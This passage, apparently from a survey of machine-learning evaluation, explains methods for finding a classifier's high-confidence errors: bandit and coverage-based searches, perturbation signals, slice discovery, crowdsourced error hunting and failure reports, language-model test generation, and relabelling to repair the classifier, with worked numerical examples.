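Their method first divides the pool into groups, each with a short description. A standard pattern-mining program lists combinations of conditions that many inputs meet. For film reviews, one pattern might be "contains *plot* and does not contain *dull*". Each pattern $q$ then gets a cost:

$$\text{cost}(q) = \lambda_1 F_{\text{in}} + \lambda_2 C_{\text{in}} + \lambda_3 L - \lambda_4 F_{\text{out}} - \lambda_5 C_{\text{out}}$$

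$F_{\text{in}}$ is the sum of the distances between the pattern's inputs and their own centre in feature space, and $F_{\text{out}}$ is the sum of their distances to the centres of the other patterns. $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the same sums for confidence, $L$ is the number of conditions in the description, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The formula therefore gives a lower value to a pattern if its inputs resemble one another, differ from those in other patterns, have similar confidences and fit a short description.

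The method looks for the set of patterns with the lowest total weight that together cover every input in the pool. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case exactly. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the pattern with the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight. If an input fits several of the chosen patterns, the method assigns it to the one with the nearest centre. For a pool of $N$ inputs, the greedy algorithm's total weight is at most about $\ln N$ times the minimum, or about seven times for a pool of 1,000. However, this guarantee assumes positive weights, and the two subtracted terms can make a weight negative.

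### Choosing a group with a bandit algorithm

The groups differ in how many errors they contain, and only queries can reveal which contain the most. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each query used to explore a new group leaves one fewer for the group with the highest error rate found so far.

The algorithm starts by querying one random input from each group. After that, it always queries the group with the highest score:

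$$\text{score}_i = \bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{u}_i$ is the mean utility of the queries in group $i$, $n_i$ is their number, and $n$ is the total number of queries. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is larger for groups with few queries, so a group can be chosen again even if its first queries had low utility.

Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that a machine's payout stays the same, but a group of inputs runs out of errors as the search uses them up. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight. After $m_i$ queries in a group that began with $N_i$ inputs, the result of its $j$-th query has the weight

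$$w_j = \frac{N_i - m_i}{N_i - j}$$

The mean $\bar{u}_i$ uses these weights, and $n_i$ becomes their sum. After five queries in a group of 20, the first result has a weight of 15/19, or about 0.79, and the latest has a weight of 1. The algorithm is called UUB, short for Bandit for Unknown Unknowns.

### A search with three groups and ten queries

Suppose a classifier has labelled 100 film reviews positive with confidence above $\tau$. Group A holds 20 reviews that quote the film's publicity, and 16 of them are actually negative. Groups B and C each hold 40 reviews, of which two are actually negative. The example omits the cost of labelling because it is the same for every review and would lower every group's mean by the same amount.

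The first three queries go to A, B and C in turn, and only the query in A finds an error. The scores then determine where the remaining queries go.

| Query | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Group queried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | A | error |
| 5 | 2.19 | 1.66 | 1.66 | A | correct |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | B | correct |
| 7 | 1.76 | 1.34 | 1.88 | C | correct |
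| 8 | 1.81 | 1.39 | 1.39 | A | error |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.43 | 1.43 | A | error |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1.47 | A | error |

The correct prediction at query 5 lowers A's mean from 1 to 0.65. B and C have had only one query each, so their bonuses are now large enough for the next two queries to go to them. Neither query finds an error. The search then returns to A and ends with five errors from ten queries, whereas ten random queries would have found two on average.

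The example also shows how much the method depends on the number of groups. With 30 groups, a budget of ten would have run out before the algorithm had tried each group once.

### What the first experiments found

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with $\tau$ at 0.65 and a budget of 20% of the pool. Their main results are for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the utility a search collects and the utility of always querying the best group.

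| Dataset | Cause of the confident errors | Critical class | Bandit algorithm with the lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences about films | Some kinds of negative sentence removed from training | Positive | UUB |
| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences | Some kinds of sentence removed from training | Objective | UUB |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive | An existing discounted algorithm, by a little |
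| 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs | Training only on black dogs and on cats that are not black | Cat | UUB |

To check the partitions separately, they computed the entropy of the errors' distribution over the groups. Entropy is zero if one group holds all the errors and highest if every group holds the same number. It was 32–37% lower than when they assigned the inputs at random to groups of the same sizes. For comparison, entropy falls by a third, from 3 bits to 2, if errors are spread evenly over four groups instead of eight. So the partitions concentrated the errors, but not into one or two groups.

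The complete method also had lower regret than random sampling, uncertainty sampling within the pool, and two searches for inputs unlike the training data. Its advantage over those two searches is the most impressive, because they had access to the training data and the bandit did not.

The image groups had recognisable contents, including white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm queried all the chihuahuas but soon stopped querying the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

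These results are good evidence that the search works when its assumptions hold. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the errors by removing particular kinds of example from the training data, which is the situation the method assumes. The Amazon reviews are closer to what a buyer of a classifier would face, and there another bandit algorithm did slightly better than UUB.

### Counting errors or covering them

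A search that only counts errors values the tenth misclassified white chihuahua as much as the first misclassified brown dog. Bansal and Weld object to this in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*. They write for someone who has bought a classifier and wants to understand its limits, so they value a new blind spot more than another example of a known one. Even within a blind spot, five scattered errors show its extent better than five near-duplicates. They also want an error on a common kind of input to count for more than one on an unusual input that may never recur. A bandit algorithm is especially prone to finding duplicates because it returns to wherever it last succeeded. In their test on the cat and dog pictures, the first five errors found by a bandit with the best possible policy were mostly tabby cats near a cage.

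Their utility scores the whole set of queries $Q$ at once. If $S$ is the set of confident errors that the queries found and $X$ is the pool, then

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x \in X} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \, \text{sim}(x, q), \qquad \text{sim}(x, q) = e^{-d(x,q)/\sigma}$$

Here $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on $x$, $d$ is the distance between two inputs, and $\sigma$ sets how far one error's influence reaches. The more an input in the pool resembles the nearest known error, the more it counts as explained. The utility is zero if the search has found no errors.

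Suppose a pool has one cluster of 20 inputs and another of 10, all with a confidence of 0.9. The similarity is 0.8 between inputs in the same cluster and 0 between clusters. The first error found in the large cluster adds $0.9 \times (1 + 19 \times 0.8) = 14.6$. A second error there adds only 0.18, because every other input in that cluster already has a similarity of 0.8 to a known error. A first error in the small cluster adds 7.4. Counting errors would add 1 in each of these three cases.

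The gain from an error can only shrink as the search finds more, a property called submodularity. If someone knew where all the errors were, picking the most valuable one at each step would therefore reach at least 63% of the best possible utility. A real search does not know this, so it multiplies each input's possible gain by an estimated probability that the classifier is wrong. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes with the results in the input's cluster:

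$$\phi_{t+1}(x) = \frac{\lambda\, \phi_0(x) + (\text{errors found in the cluster})}{\lambda + (\text{queries made in the cluster})}$$

With a starting estimate $\phi_0$ of 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 5, three errors in four queries raise the estimate to $3.5/9 = 0.39$. The 63% guarantee no longer applies, because any query may reveal a correct prediction and add nothing.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets, this time leaving all black cats out of the training pictures and making "dog" the critical class. They compared their search with UUB and with a greedy search that was given every error in advance.

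| Dataset | Gain in coverage utility over UUB | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Sentences about films | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The gains over UUB are less impressive than they look because, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, UUB was designed to maximise something else. Their comparison with uncertainty sampling has a more serious problem. They reported that their search beat uncertainty sampling on all four datasets, but Maurer and Bennette, in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, later repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each dataset and found the opposite every time. Querying the least certain inputs above $\tau$ gave higher coverage utility than the search designed to maximise it.

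They attribute this to the formula, which uses the confidence of the inputs near an error but ignores the confidence of the error itself. An error with confidence 0.66 is easy to find and can still "cover" a neighbour at 0.99, so a search can score well by collecting errors from just above the threshold. Their result is probably the more reliable of the two because it uses 1,000 samples per dataset.

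Maurer and Bennette proposed a replacement that gives a reward of $\ln(1/(1-c))$ for an error made with confidence $c$. The reward is 1.2 at a confidence of 0.70 and 4.6 at 0.99. They subtract a penalty for inputs far from any known error, and they predict where the next error will be with a small logistic regression model fitted to the oracle's answers. On the pictures, their search had a median Standardized Discovery Ratio 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of UUB. On the two sets of short sentences, where most of the overconfidence was just above the threshold, all the searches did about equally well.

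The worry about duplicates may also have been exaggerated. Over 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets, Bennette and colleagues found that UUB, the coverage search and random sampling all spread their queries about equally widely. They later wrote that a reward for diversity may not matter in practice. Their measure doesn't quite settle the question, because it includes queries where the classifier's prediction was correct. A search could spread its queries across the pool and still find all its errors in one small region.

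Bansal and Weld also caution that someone who wants to improve a classifier directly would probably do better with ordinary active learning than by searching for confident errors. Much of the later work on repairing classifiers nevertheless starts from these errors.

### Using perturbations to find overconfidence

The searches described so far learn only from the oracle. Bennette and colleagues used how easily a prediction changes as a signal, since measuring it requires no labels. Suppose a classifier labels two pictures "cat", both with 0.95 confidence. A tiny change to the pixels turns one prediction into "dog", while the other stays "cat" even after a much larger change. The first prediction may rest on a fragile feature, such as a pale background, and its confidence may be too high.

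They define the adversarial distance of an image $x$ as

$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{MAE}(x, x') - F(c_x)$$

where $x'$ is a changed version of $x$ that gets a different label, MAE is the mean absolute difference between the pixels of the two, and $F(c_x)$ is the typical size of that difference for predictions with the same confidence. If predictions at 0.95 typically need a mean change of 0.03 and a picture needs only 0.01, its adversarial distance is −0.02. The search computes this for the whole pool and sends the lowest values to the oracle.

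The researchers found $x'$ with an attack that needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts from a heavily distorted image with a different label and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the different label. They estimated $F$ by fitting a smooth curve through the results for the pool. Without subtracting $F$, the method would mostly pick low-confidence predictions, like uncertainty sampling, because predictions near the decision boundary are easy to change.

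The team tested the search on three image classifiers with different faults. One was trained without black cats, one was trained on colour photographs of faces and then given grey ones, and one was trained for too long on pictures of footwear. Each run drew 2,000 images from the test set and allowed 50 queries. After 20 queries on the cat and dog pictures, the search had found four times as many errors as the classifier's confidences implied, and after 50 it had still found more than twice as many. UUB, the coverage search and random sampling stayed close to the expected number. The errors were mostly light-coloured dogs or dogs on light backgrounds, which fits a classifier that had learned to associate pale colours with cats. The search found fewer errors in total than the coverage search because it chose inputs on which the classifier was more confident.

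In a 2021 paper, Bennette and colleagues extended the method beyond images. They trained a neural network to imitate the black-box classifier's confidence, then used it to work out how to change an input. On a set of film sentences, where the classifier was only slightly overconfident, the method found about as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied. On a set of speech sounds, it found about twice as many as implied. It also beat the other searches on a small set of yeast proteins. All three classifiers were support vector machines, an older kind of model. Each sentence had been reduced to ten numbers, so the method didn't have to find a small change to an actual sentence that kept its meaning. The researchers expect the imitation step to work less well on inputs with many features.

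All these searches date from 2016 to 2021, and the classifiers were decision trees, logistic regressions, support vector machines and small neural networks. The partitions and the bandit could be applied to a current language model that classifies text, since they need only labels, confidences and some features. It is less clear that adversarial distance would work there, because it relies on confident errors being easier to disturb than confident correct answers, and Okutomi found no noticeable difference between the two in language models.

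### Slice discovery when labels exist

A team with a labelled validation set can list its classifier's errors without an oracle, but it still has to work out what the errors have in common. Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar inputs, or slices, on which a model performs badly. The team then tries to describe each slice in words.

Early methods cluster the model's internal representations of the inputs. GEORGE (2020) reduces these to two dimensions and clusters the inputs within each class. Domino (2022) represents images with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It groups similar images that the classifier mispredicts in similar ways, then retrieves a phrase that fits each group. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that such clusters often lack coherence because the representations mix many properties together. Later methods therefore tag the data with attributes,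 then look for combinations of tags on which the classifier performs poorly.

Most of these methods search for errors at any confidence level, so a team looking for blind spots in the sense used here would have to keep only those at or above $\tau$. Spotlight comes closest to doing this by itself because it searches for dense regions of high loss, and more confident errors have higher loss. In a two-class task, an error at 0.95 confidence has a loss of 3.0, while one at 0.55 has a loss of 0.8.

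A person may be able to describe a slice and still be wrong about where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such descriptions were true. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed 15 computer science students the top 20 images from each of several slices. Some slices came from the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each slice, the student described the kind of photograph on which the model seemed to fail. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted the description, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

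The students produced 180 hypotheses, and the researchers found enough matching photographs to check 136. Among those checked, 73% of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students also found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors. About 13 of the 20 images in a slice fitted the student's description, compared with about nine for random errors.

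However, a hypothesis was no more likely to be correct when its description matched more of the images. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. This can happen when an algorithm groups similar errors. Suppose a model detects 80% of trains, with or without snow, and the data include 100 photographs of trains in snow. The algorithm may return the 20 in which the model missed the train. Someone who sees only those 20 is likely to conclude that snow is the problem, even though the model detected the train in the other 80.

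The three students who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices. The study was small and its participants were students, so the exact percentages may not hold for professional teams. Those teams probably still need to test a description on new examples, including ones the model got right, before spending money on a repair, because that need follows from how the algorithms select images.

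### Newer methods

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) addresses unreliable descriptions by taking them from inside the model. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts such as "medium size" or "lake background" and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The method changes one concept at a time to find which concepts most affect the wrong predictions. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts and describes each cluster with the concepts that best explain which errors belong to it.

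They tested it on four image datasets with known blind spots. For each blind spot, they took the slice that matched it best and counted how many of the slice's ten most typical images belonged to the blind spot. With jointly trained concept models, an average of 83% to 100% did, depending on the dataset, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino. Spotlight reached at most 25% on any model they tried. They suggest that high loss alone does not separate one kind of failure from another.

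In one case, the description linked a slice of errors on pictures of land birds to the birds' size, although the background was the obvious guess. The concept model wrongly judged these birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Models tend to mistake land birds for water birds when the background is water, but this one classified about 80% of such pictures correctly. A team that had only collected more pictures of land birds near lakes might have missed the size error.

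The test favoured the method because its concepts included the attributes that defined the known blind spots, such as the background. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels and requires training a concept model first. The descriptions are then of that model's errors, which may differ from those of the classifier already in use. The researchers also compared the descriptions only by example, so Johnson's question of whether such descriptions help people form correct hypotheses remains open for this method.

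*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) returns to the setting with a labelling budget. The true class of every text is known, but labels for whether a text belongs to a particular slice are scarce. A person labels a few texts as inside or outside the slice, a classifier learns the slice from those labels, and active learning chooses which texts the person labels next. The experiments are on toxic language, where a slice may be easy for a person to recognise but hard to isolate by clustering.

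A method that searches a fixed collection of inputs cannot find failures on kinds of input that the collection lacks. If a pool contains no white dogs, no choice of queries will show that the classifier takes them for cats. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for slices in tasks that concern individual objects in an image, notes that statistics may not reveal a failure that is rare in the evaluation data. *FailureAtlas* avoids the fixed collection by actively exploring prompts for image-generation models, but each test requires a new image, which makes the search slow and expensive.

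## Finding errors with people and language models

People can use knowledge from outside the data to look for a classifier's errors. Anyone who knows that dogs can be white can find a photograph of a white dog and run it through the classifier, even if the pool contains none.

Panos Ipeirotis, one of the researchers behind *Beat the Machine*, told the NYU Center for Data Science in an interview that machine-learning systems implicitly assume a "closed world" made up of the data at hand, while people are much better at thinking of examples that the data may lack. At the time, he was working on a system to detect misconduct in financial institutions. The data already contained past cases, so his team asked independent financial analysts to think up cases that nobody had caught yet.

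An idea about where a classifier fails is of limited use if the search is restricted to an existing pool of examples. Google's CATS4ML challenge, for example, restricted participants to 24 preselected labels and to photographs in Open Images, an existing public collection. Someone who suspected that classifiers fail on muffins photographed from below could not test the idea if the collection had no such photograph.

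### Beat the Machine

*Beat the Machine* followed a method that had given its users false confidence. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) describes paying workers to find web pages on a topic as training examples, which is useful when the topic is rare. The workers had no incentive to look for anything new, and after a while they sent in pages much like earlier ones. The classifier scored very well in tests on the collected pages but made high-confidence errors on other kinds of pages.

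Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid for errors instead of examples. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted addresses of web pages they expected a classifier to mislabel. Trusted judges, who were student interns in the experiments, then supplied the true labels. The team tested two classifiers this way, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

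The first design paid workers one cent for every five addresses and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. It worked poorly because workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The team then showed them the classifier's answer immediately, along with a provisional bonus. Workers responded by looking for the easy errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful, although the firm mainly wanted hateful pages that the classifier had missed. Some also submitted random pages and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong.

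Splitting the task in two fixed much of this. In one version, people looked only for offensive pages that the classifier would pass, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it would block. In the first version, the system could reject a page at once if the classifier clearly recognised it as hateful, so people gained nothing by disputing a correct answer.

The final design also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for an error made with confidence close to 100%, and proportionally less for an error at 75%. Workers also earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right but was unsure about, such as a hateful page with a 60% score for hate speech.

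For comparison, the judges also checked a stratified random sample. The team divided the range of classifier scores into equal bins and drew the same number of pages from each. Stratified sampling finds many more errors than plain random sampling because it includes far more pages on which the classifier is uncertain.

| Classifier | Error rate in the stratified sample | Error rate among workers' submissions |
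|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The two columns do not measure the same effort. Workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page and could drop any page it got right, so the 27% covers only the pages they chose to submit. It's a little surprising that the figure isn't higher. Some of the other 73% probably earned the small bonus for uncertainty, or were pages on which the judges disagreed with the worker.

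The cost per error was probably similar too. Ipeirotis reports that in a task about adult content, a student labelled 200 websites an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents each. At that price, a stratified sample with a 9% error rate costs about 83 cents per error. With a 27% error rate, the judges check 3.7 submissions per error, which costs 28 cents, and the bonus adds up to 50 cents, for a total of just under 80 cents.

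The errors the workers found were much more serious, though. In a quarter of them, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the stratified sample were near the decision boundary. At the same rough prices, finding one of these fully confident errors costs about three dollars, compared with $1,500 for finding one missed hateful page by checking about 20,000 random pages.

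Attenberg and colleagues do not report how many workers took part. If a few inventive people found most of the serious errors, another team might not get the same result with its own workers.

### What the workers found

The team found that the workers' errors were coherent, as described earlier, by training a second model on them. They trained another model on the pages from the stratified sample, which were harder to learn from. They then tested each model on the other set of pages, and neither did well. This is good evidence that the two methods find different kinds of error, so a firm that already checks stratified samples would still learn something from the workers.

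One pattern among the errors was pornography in several languages. Ipeirotis notes that once people had found such a weakness, they kept submitting pages that exploited it. Each new confident error earned another large bonus, although the firm already knew about the problem. He proposed paying the most for confident errors that the firm could not have predicted, less for confident errors of a known kind, and the least for errors where the classifier was uncertain. He also wanted to pay more for errors that were common on the web. Bansal and Weld later built similar preferences into their search of a fixed pool.

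The judges verified every error, but nobody stated a pattern in words and then tested it on new pages. For example, the pattern "the classifier misses pornography in foreign languages" may hold for all such pages or only for those that workers submitted. To find out, the firm would have had to collect foreign-language pages without looking at the classifier's answers, then count its errors. The team could predict where the classifier would fail, but according to Ipeirotis, it could not add the errors to the existing classifier without worsening its performance.

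### Counterexamples to readable rules

A worker who can see only the classifier's answers has to guess what it relies on. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave workers a readable approximation. Their method starts by training a small decision tree to distinguish inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the critical class from all other inputs. Each path through the tree becomes a short rule about which words are present or absent. For film reviews, with "positive" as the critical class, a rule might be

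$$\text{contains } best \;\text{ and does not contain }\; bad \;\Rightarrow\; \text{positive}$$

The worker sees a review from the pool that fits the rule and that the classifier confidently labels positive. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports a confident error. If it is positive, the worker tries to edit it so that its true label becomes negative but it still fits the rule. A worker who cannot do this rejects the task.

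Suppose the review is "the best film of the year" and the classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. If the total is 2.0, the confidence in "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-2.0}) = 0.88$. The worker changes the text to "not the best film of the year", which is negative even though it still contains *best* and lacks *bad*. If *not* has a weight of −0.4, the total falls to 1.6 and the confidence falls only to 0.83. This is still above $\tau = 0.65$, so the edit has produced a confident error.

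As in the earlier searches, a bandit algorithm chooses the next rule. Each confident error adds 1 to the reward, and each of the three actions subtracts a fixed amount. The algorithm estimates how often a rule leads to an error in the pool, how often an edit produces one, and how often workers give up.

Vandenhof and Law ran the task on Mechanical Turk with three datasets and compared its total utility with that of UUB, the bandit search by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

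| Dataset | Gain in utility over UUB |
|---|---|
| 10,000 film reviews | 67.5% |
| 500,000 food reviews from Amazon | 32.1% |
| 5,000 text messages, spam or not | 68.5% |

The paper does not give the number of workers. Workers confirmed many errors already in the pool and wrote many new ones, so both parts of the method contributed substantially. The choice of rule mattered less than expected, since picking rules at random gave about the same utility as the bandit algorithm. Compared with letting workers edit texts without a rule, using rules helped a great deal on the food reviews and text messages but did not help on the film reviews. The precision of the rules on the film reviews was only 60.7%, so following a rule often did not lead to a confident "positive".

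The gains over UUB are partly due to how the comparison was set up. UUB could only choose texts from the pool, while the workers could also write them, and the percentages depend on the costs that the researchers assigned to each action. The researchers also created the blind spots by removing a cluster of training data. The classifier ignored word order, which makes it easy to fool with *not*. A modern language model handles simple negation much better, and a rule about two words would probably approximate its predictions poorly.

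Some labels may also be wrong, because the method assumes that workers know the true label of a text they have edited. A worker who writes "not the best film of the year, but close" may label it negative when most readers would not. *Beat the Machine* instead sent submissions to separate judges.

The classifier's prediction on an edited text shows whether that edit worked. It does not show how often real reviewers write such sentences, or how often the classifier fails on them. The rules do not give these rates either, because they describe where the classifier is confident, not where it is wrong. A team would still have to turn the successful edits into a hypothesis, such as "the classifier misses negated praise", and test it on reviews that were not written to fool the classifier.

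### From a few errors to many

Once people have found a few errors of one kind, a program can search a large dataset for more. *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) combines these two steps in a workflow called Patterned Beat the Machine. Crowd workers label an initial set of confident errors, which must come from a method such as *Beat the Machine*. The labelled errors then train a second model, the expansion classifier, which searches an unlabelled dataset for similar inputs.

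The expansion classifier has to recognise the pattern, which is often difficult, as Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 reviews in a pool quote the film's publicity. If the expansion classifier finds 80% of them but also picks out 5% of the other reviews, it returns 800 reviews that fit the pattern and 2,450 that don't. About a quarter of the results fit, compared with 2% of the whole pool, but people still have to read them before drawing any conclusion about the original classifier.

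Applying the expansion classifier to new data would also test the pattern more fairly, because it selects reviews that resemble earlier errors whether or not the original classifier got them wrong. If the original classifier mislabelled 300 of the 800 reviews that quote publicity, its estimated error rate is 37.5% on the reviews the expansion classifier can recognise. This estimate may be too high for the pattern as a whole, since the expansion classifier is most likely to miss the reviews that look least like the initial errors.

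### Failure reports

Cabrera and colleagues asked people to explain errors as well as find them. They proposed that anyone who sees a system fail write a sentence about how or why it failed, much as software users file bug reports. A single report proves little, because a classifier's error can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Developers therefore need to read many reports together, and the team built a program called Deblinder to help them do so.

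Their main test used a neural network that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. Its accuracy was over 99%. The team showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs that the network had got wrong, three at a time, and paid them $1 for a task of about five minutes. The workers wrote 163 reports, which corresponds to about 55 completed tasks. One worker blamed an error on rimless, reflective glasses. The team also tried short tags but found that they lost too much detail.

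Deblinder extracts common phrases from the reports and places them on a map, with phrases of similar meaning close together. A developer can click on a phrase such as *thin* or *transparent*, read the reports it came from and group them under a hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, the developer can either search Flickr for new pictures that fit it, run the classifier on them and count the errors, or edit a picture, for example by darkening the frames of clear glasses, and see whether the prediction changes.

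Both tests address weaknesses that the researchers identify in the reports. Workers see only the errors, as the students in Johnson's study did, so they may often mention clear glasses even if the classifier is usually right about photographs with clear glasses. Testing the classifier on new pictures helps with this problem. A report may also give the wrong reason for the errors, and edited pictures help with that. For example, if everyone with clear glasses in the failed photographs wore them low on the nose, the position may have caused the errors.

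Ten practitioners tried the program in sessions of up to an hour. Eight were doctoral students and two were software developers, all with at least three years of machine learning experience. Each had to create and test two or three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis about the errors | Practitioners who proposed it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or no rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Eyes covered | 4 |
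| Bad image quality | 2 |
| Person looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Glasses in an odd position | 1 |

Eight of the ten practitioners took their hypotheses from the map of phrases, while the other two already had their own. The overlap in the table suggests that the program shows different people the same patterns. It is weaker evidence that the patterns are real, because everyone read the same 163 reports. The practitioners tried the tests on new pictures, but the published results give the number of people who proposed each hypothesis and not the classifier's error rate for each one.

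The researchers tested some of the hypotheses together by retraining the classifier. They added 673 new photographs from the web showing clear glasses or covered faces to one version's training set, 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses to a second, and 600 more photographs from the original collection to a third. At almost every training set size, the version with photographs from the suspected blind spots had the best F1 score, which combines the share of glasses a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The advantage shrank as the training set grew.

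This supports the idea that the suspected groups were under-represented in the training data. It cannot show which hypotheses were right, because the new photographs mixed two of them. The photographs also did not include tinted lenses as a separate group, although half the practitioners had suggested them.

Like most slice discovery methods, this one does not separate confident errors from the rest. In this experiment, the researchers also already had labels for the failed photographs, so the workers explained the errors but did not discover them. People using a deployed system could report failures on inputs that no test set contains. In the researchers' scenario, travellers at a passport kiosk report that it has missed their glasses. But users can report only what they notice and understand. The practitioners thought the method would suit pedestrian detection and image captions, where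 mistakes are usually obvious, but not financial data or raw signals.

Plain descriptions were useful in a second test, which had 55 reports about an image-captioning model. *Frisbee* was one of the most common words in the reports because the model described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee, whether or not they had one.

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives users statistical tools for testing what causes an error. A user might notice that many misclassified cats are on grass and mark patches of grass in a few pictures as a concept. The program then separately measures how strongly the classifier associates grass with dogs and how much grass contributes to the wrong predictions. An association may exist without causing many errors, for example if the classifier gives more weight to the shape of the ears. The program can also try to remove an association and show what changes.

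### Language models as searchers

People need time to think of each idea, which limits how many kinds of input a team can try. A language model trained on a large part of the web can suggest hundreds of dialects, formats and forms of sarcasm in minutes, and its training data includes plenty of text about white dogs.

Ribeiro and Lundberg developed an early version of this approach in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). A person writes a few test inputs on a topic, such as polite complaints, and a language model writes more in the same style. The program runs them through the classifier and lists the likely failures first. The person keeps the valid ones, which then guide the language model's next suggestions. In experiments on eight tasks, users were five to ten times as effective at finding failures as with existing methods.

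The method uses only new inputs, so it is not limited to an existing pool, and a person rejects tests whose expected answer is wrong. But it steers towards failures, so the number of failures it finds is not an error rate. Fifty failures on polite complaints could come from 60 attempts or from 5,000. To estimate the error rate on polite complaints, a team would have to generate a new set of them without using the classifier's answers and count all the results.

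Later methods also have the language model form the hypothesis. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It uses sentences about the images to find differences between correct predictions and errors, and a language model turns these differences into hypotheses that a program can test, such as that a classifier for a lung condition depends on the presence of a chest tube. The method then compares the classifier's performance on images with and without the suspected attribute, including both correct predictions and errors. This tests the hypothesis on fresh data only if the images differ from the ones used to form it, and it cannot test an attribute that no available image has.

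Language models can propose patterns with little effort, so most of the work is checking them. Suppose a model proposes 200 patterns. Ten are real blind spots where the classifier is wrong 25% of the time, and on the other 190 its error rate is the usual 5%. A team labels 20 new inputs for each pattern and keeps the patterns with at least three errors. After 4,000 labels, it has kept, on average, nine real blind spots and 14 false ones. Testing the 23 remaining patterns on 20 new inputs each, with the same cutoff, takes 460 more labels and leaves about eight real blind spots and one false one.

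The language model could also write those inputs, which would save the work of collecting them. A person would still need to check the labels, because a model asked for a sarcastic negative review may write one that most readers find sincere. Generated reviews also tend to be tidier and more typical than real ones, so the classifier's error rate may differ between the two.

A language model's outside knowledge also ends with its training, so if studios later adopt a new style of publicity, the model cannot suggest that style unless someone describes it in the prompt. The company's moderators and customers would probably notice the resulting errors first, but they would need somewhere to report them.

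## Repairing a classifier with the errors already found

Relabelling is the simplest way to use the errors a search has found. A team gives each error its true label, adds it to the training set and retrains the classifier, either from scratch or from its current weights. The team then tests the new version on inputs it did not use in the search or the training. Lippmann and colleagues go further and generate synthetic examples from descriptions of what the errors have in common.

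### What one relabelled error changes

Suppose a classifier describes each animal with two numbers. Paleness runs from −1 for black to 1 for white, and snout length runs from −1 for short to 1 for long. The classifier computes a score for "cat" and turns it into a probability:

$$s = w_1 \cdot \text{paleness} + w_2 \cdot \text{snout}, \qquad p(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training on black dogs and white cats has produced weights of 3 for colour and −0.5 for snout. The decision boundary, the line where the score is zero, therefore separates pale animals from dark ones almost regardless of their snouts. The classifier gives a white dog, with both features at 1, a score of 2.5 and labels it "cat" with a confidence of 0.92.

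The team now relabels this dog and trains on it. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's value and to the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities. The gap is 0.92 for the white dog and 0.03 for a white cat, so one confident error changes the weights about as much as 30 correctly classified cats. With a step size of 0.5, the weights change as follows.

| Steps | Colour weight | Snout weight | Prediction for the white dog |
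|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −0.50 | cat, 0.92 |
| 1 | 2.54 | −0.96 | cat, 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.12 | −1.38 | cat, 0.68 |
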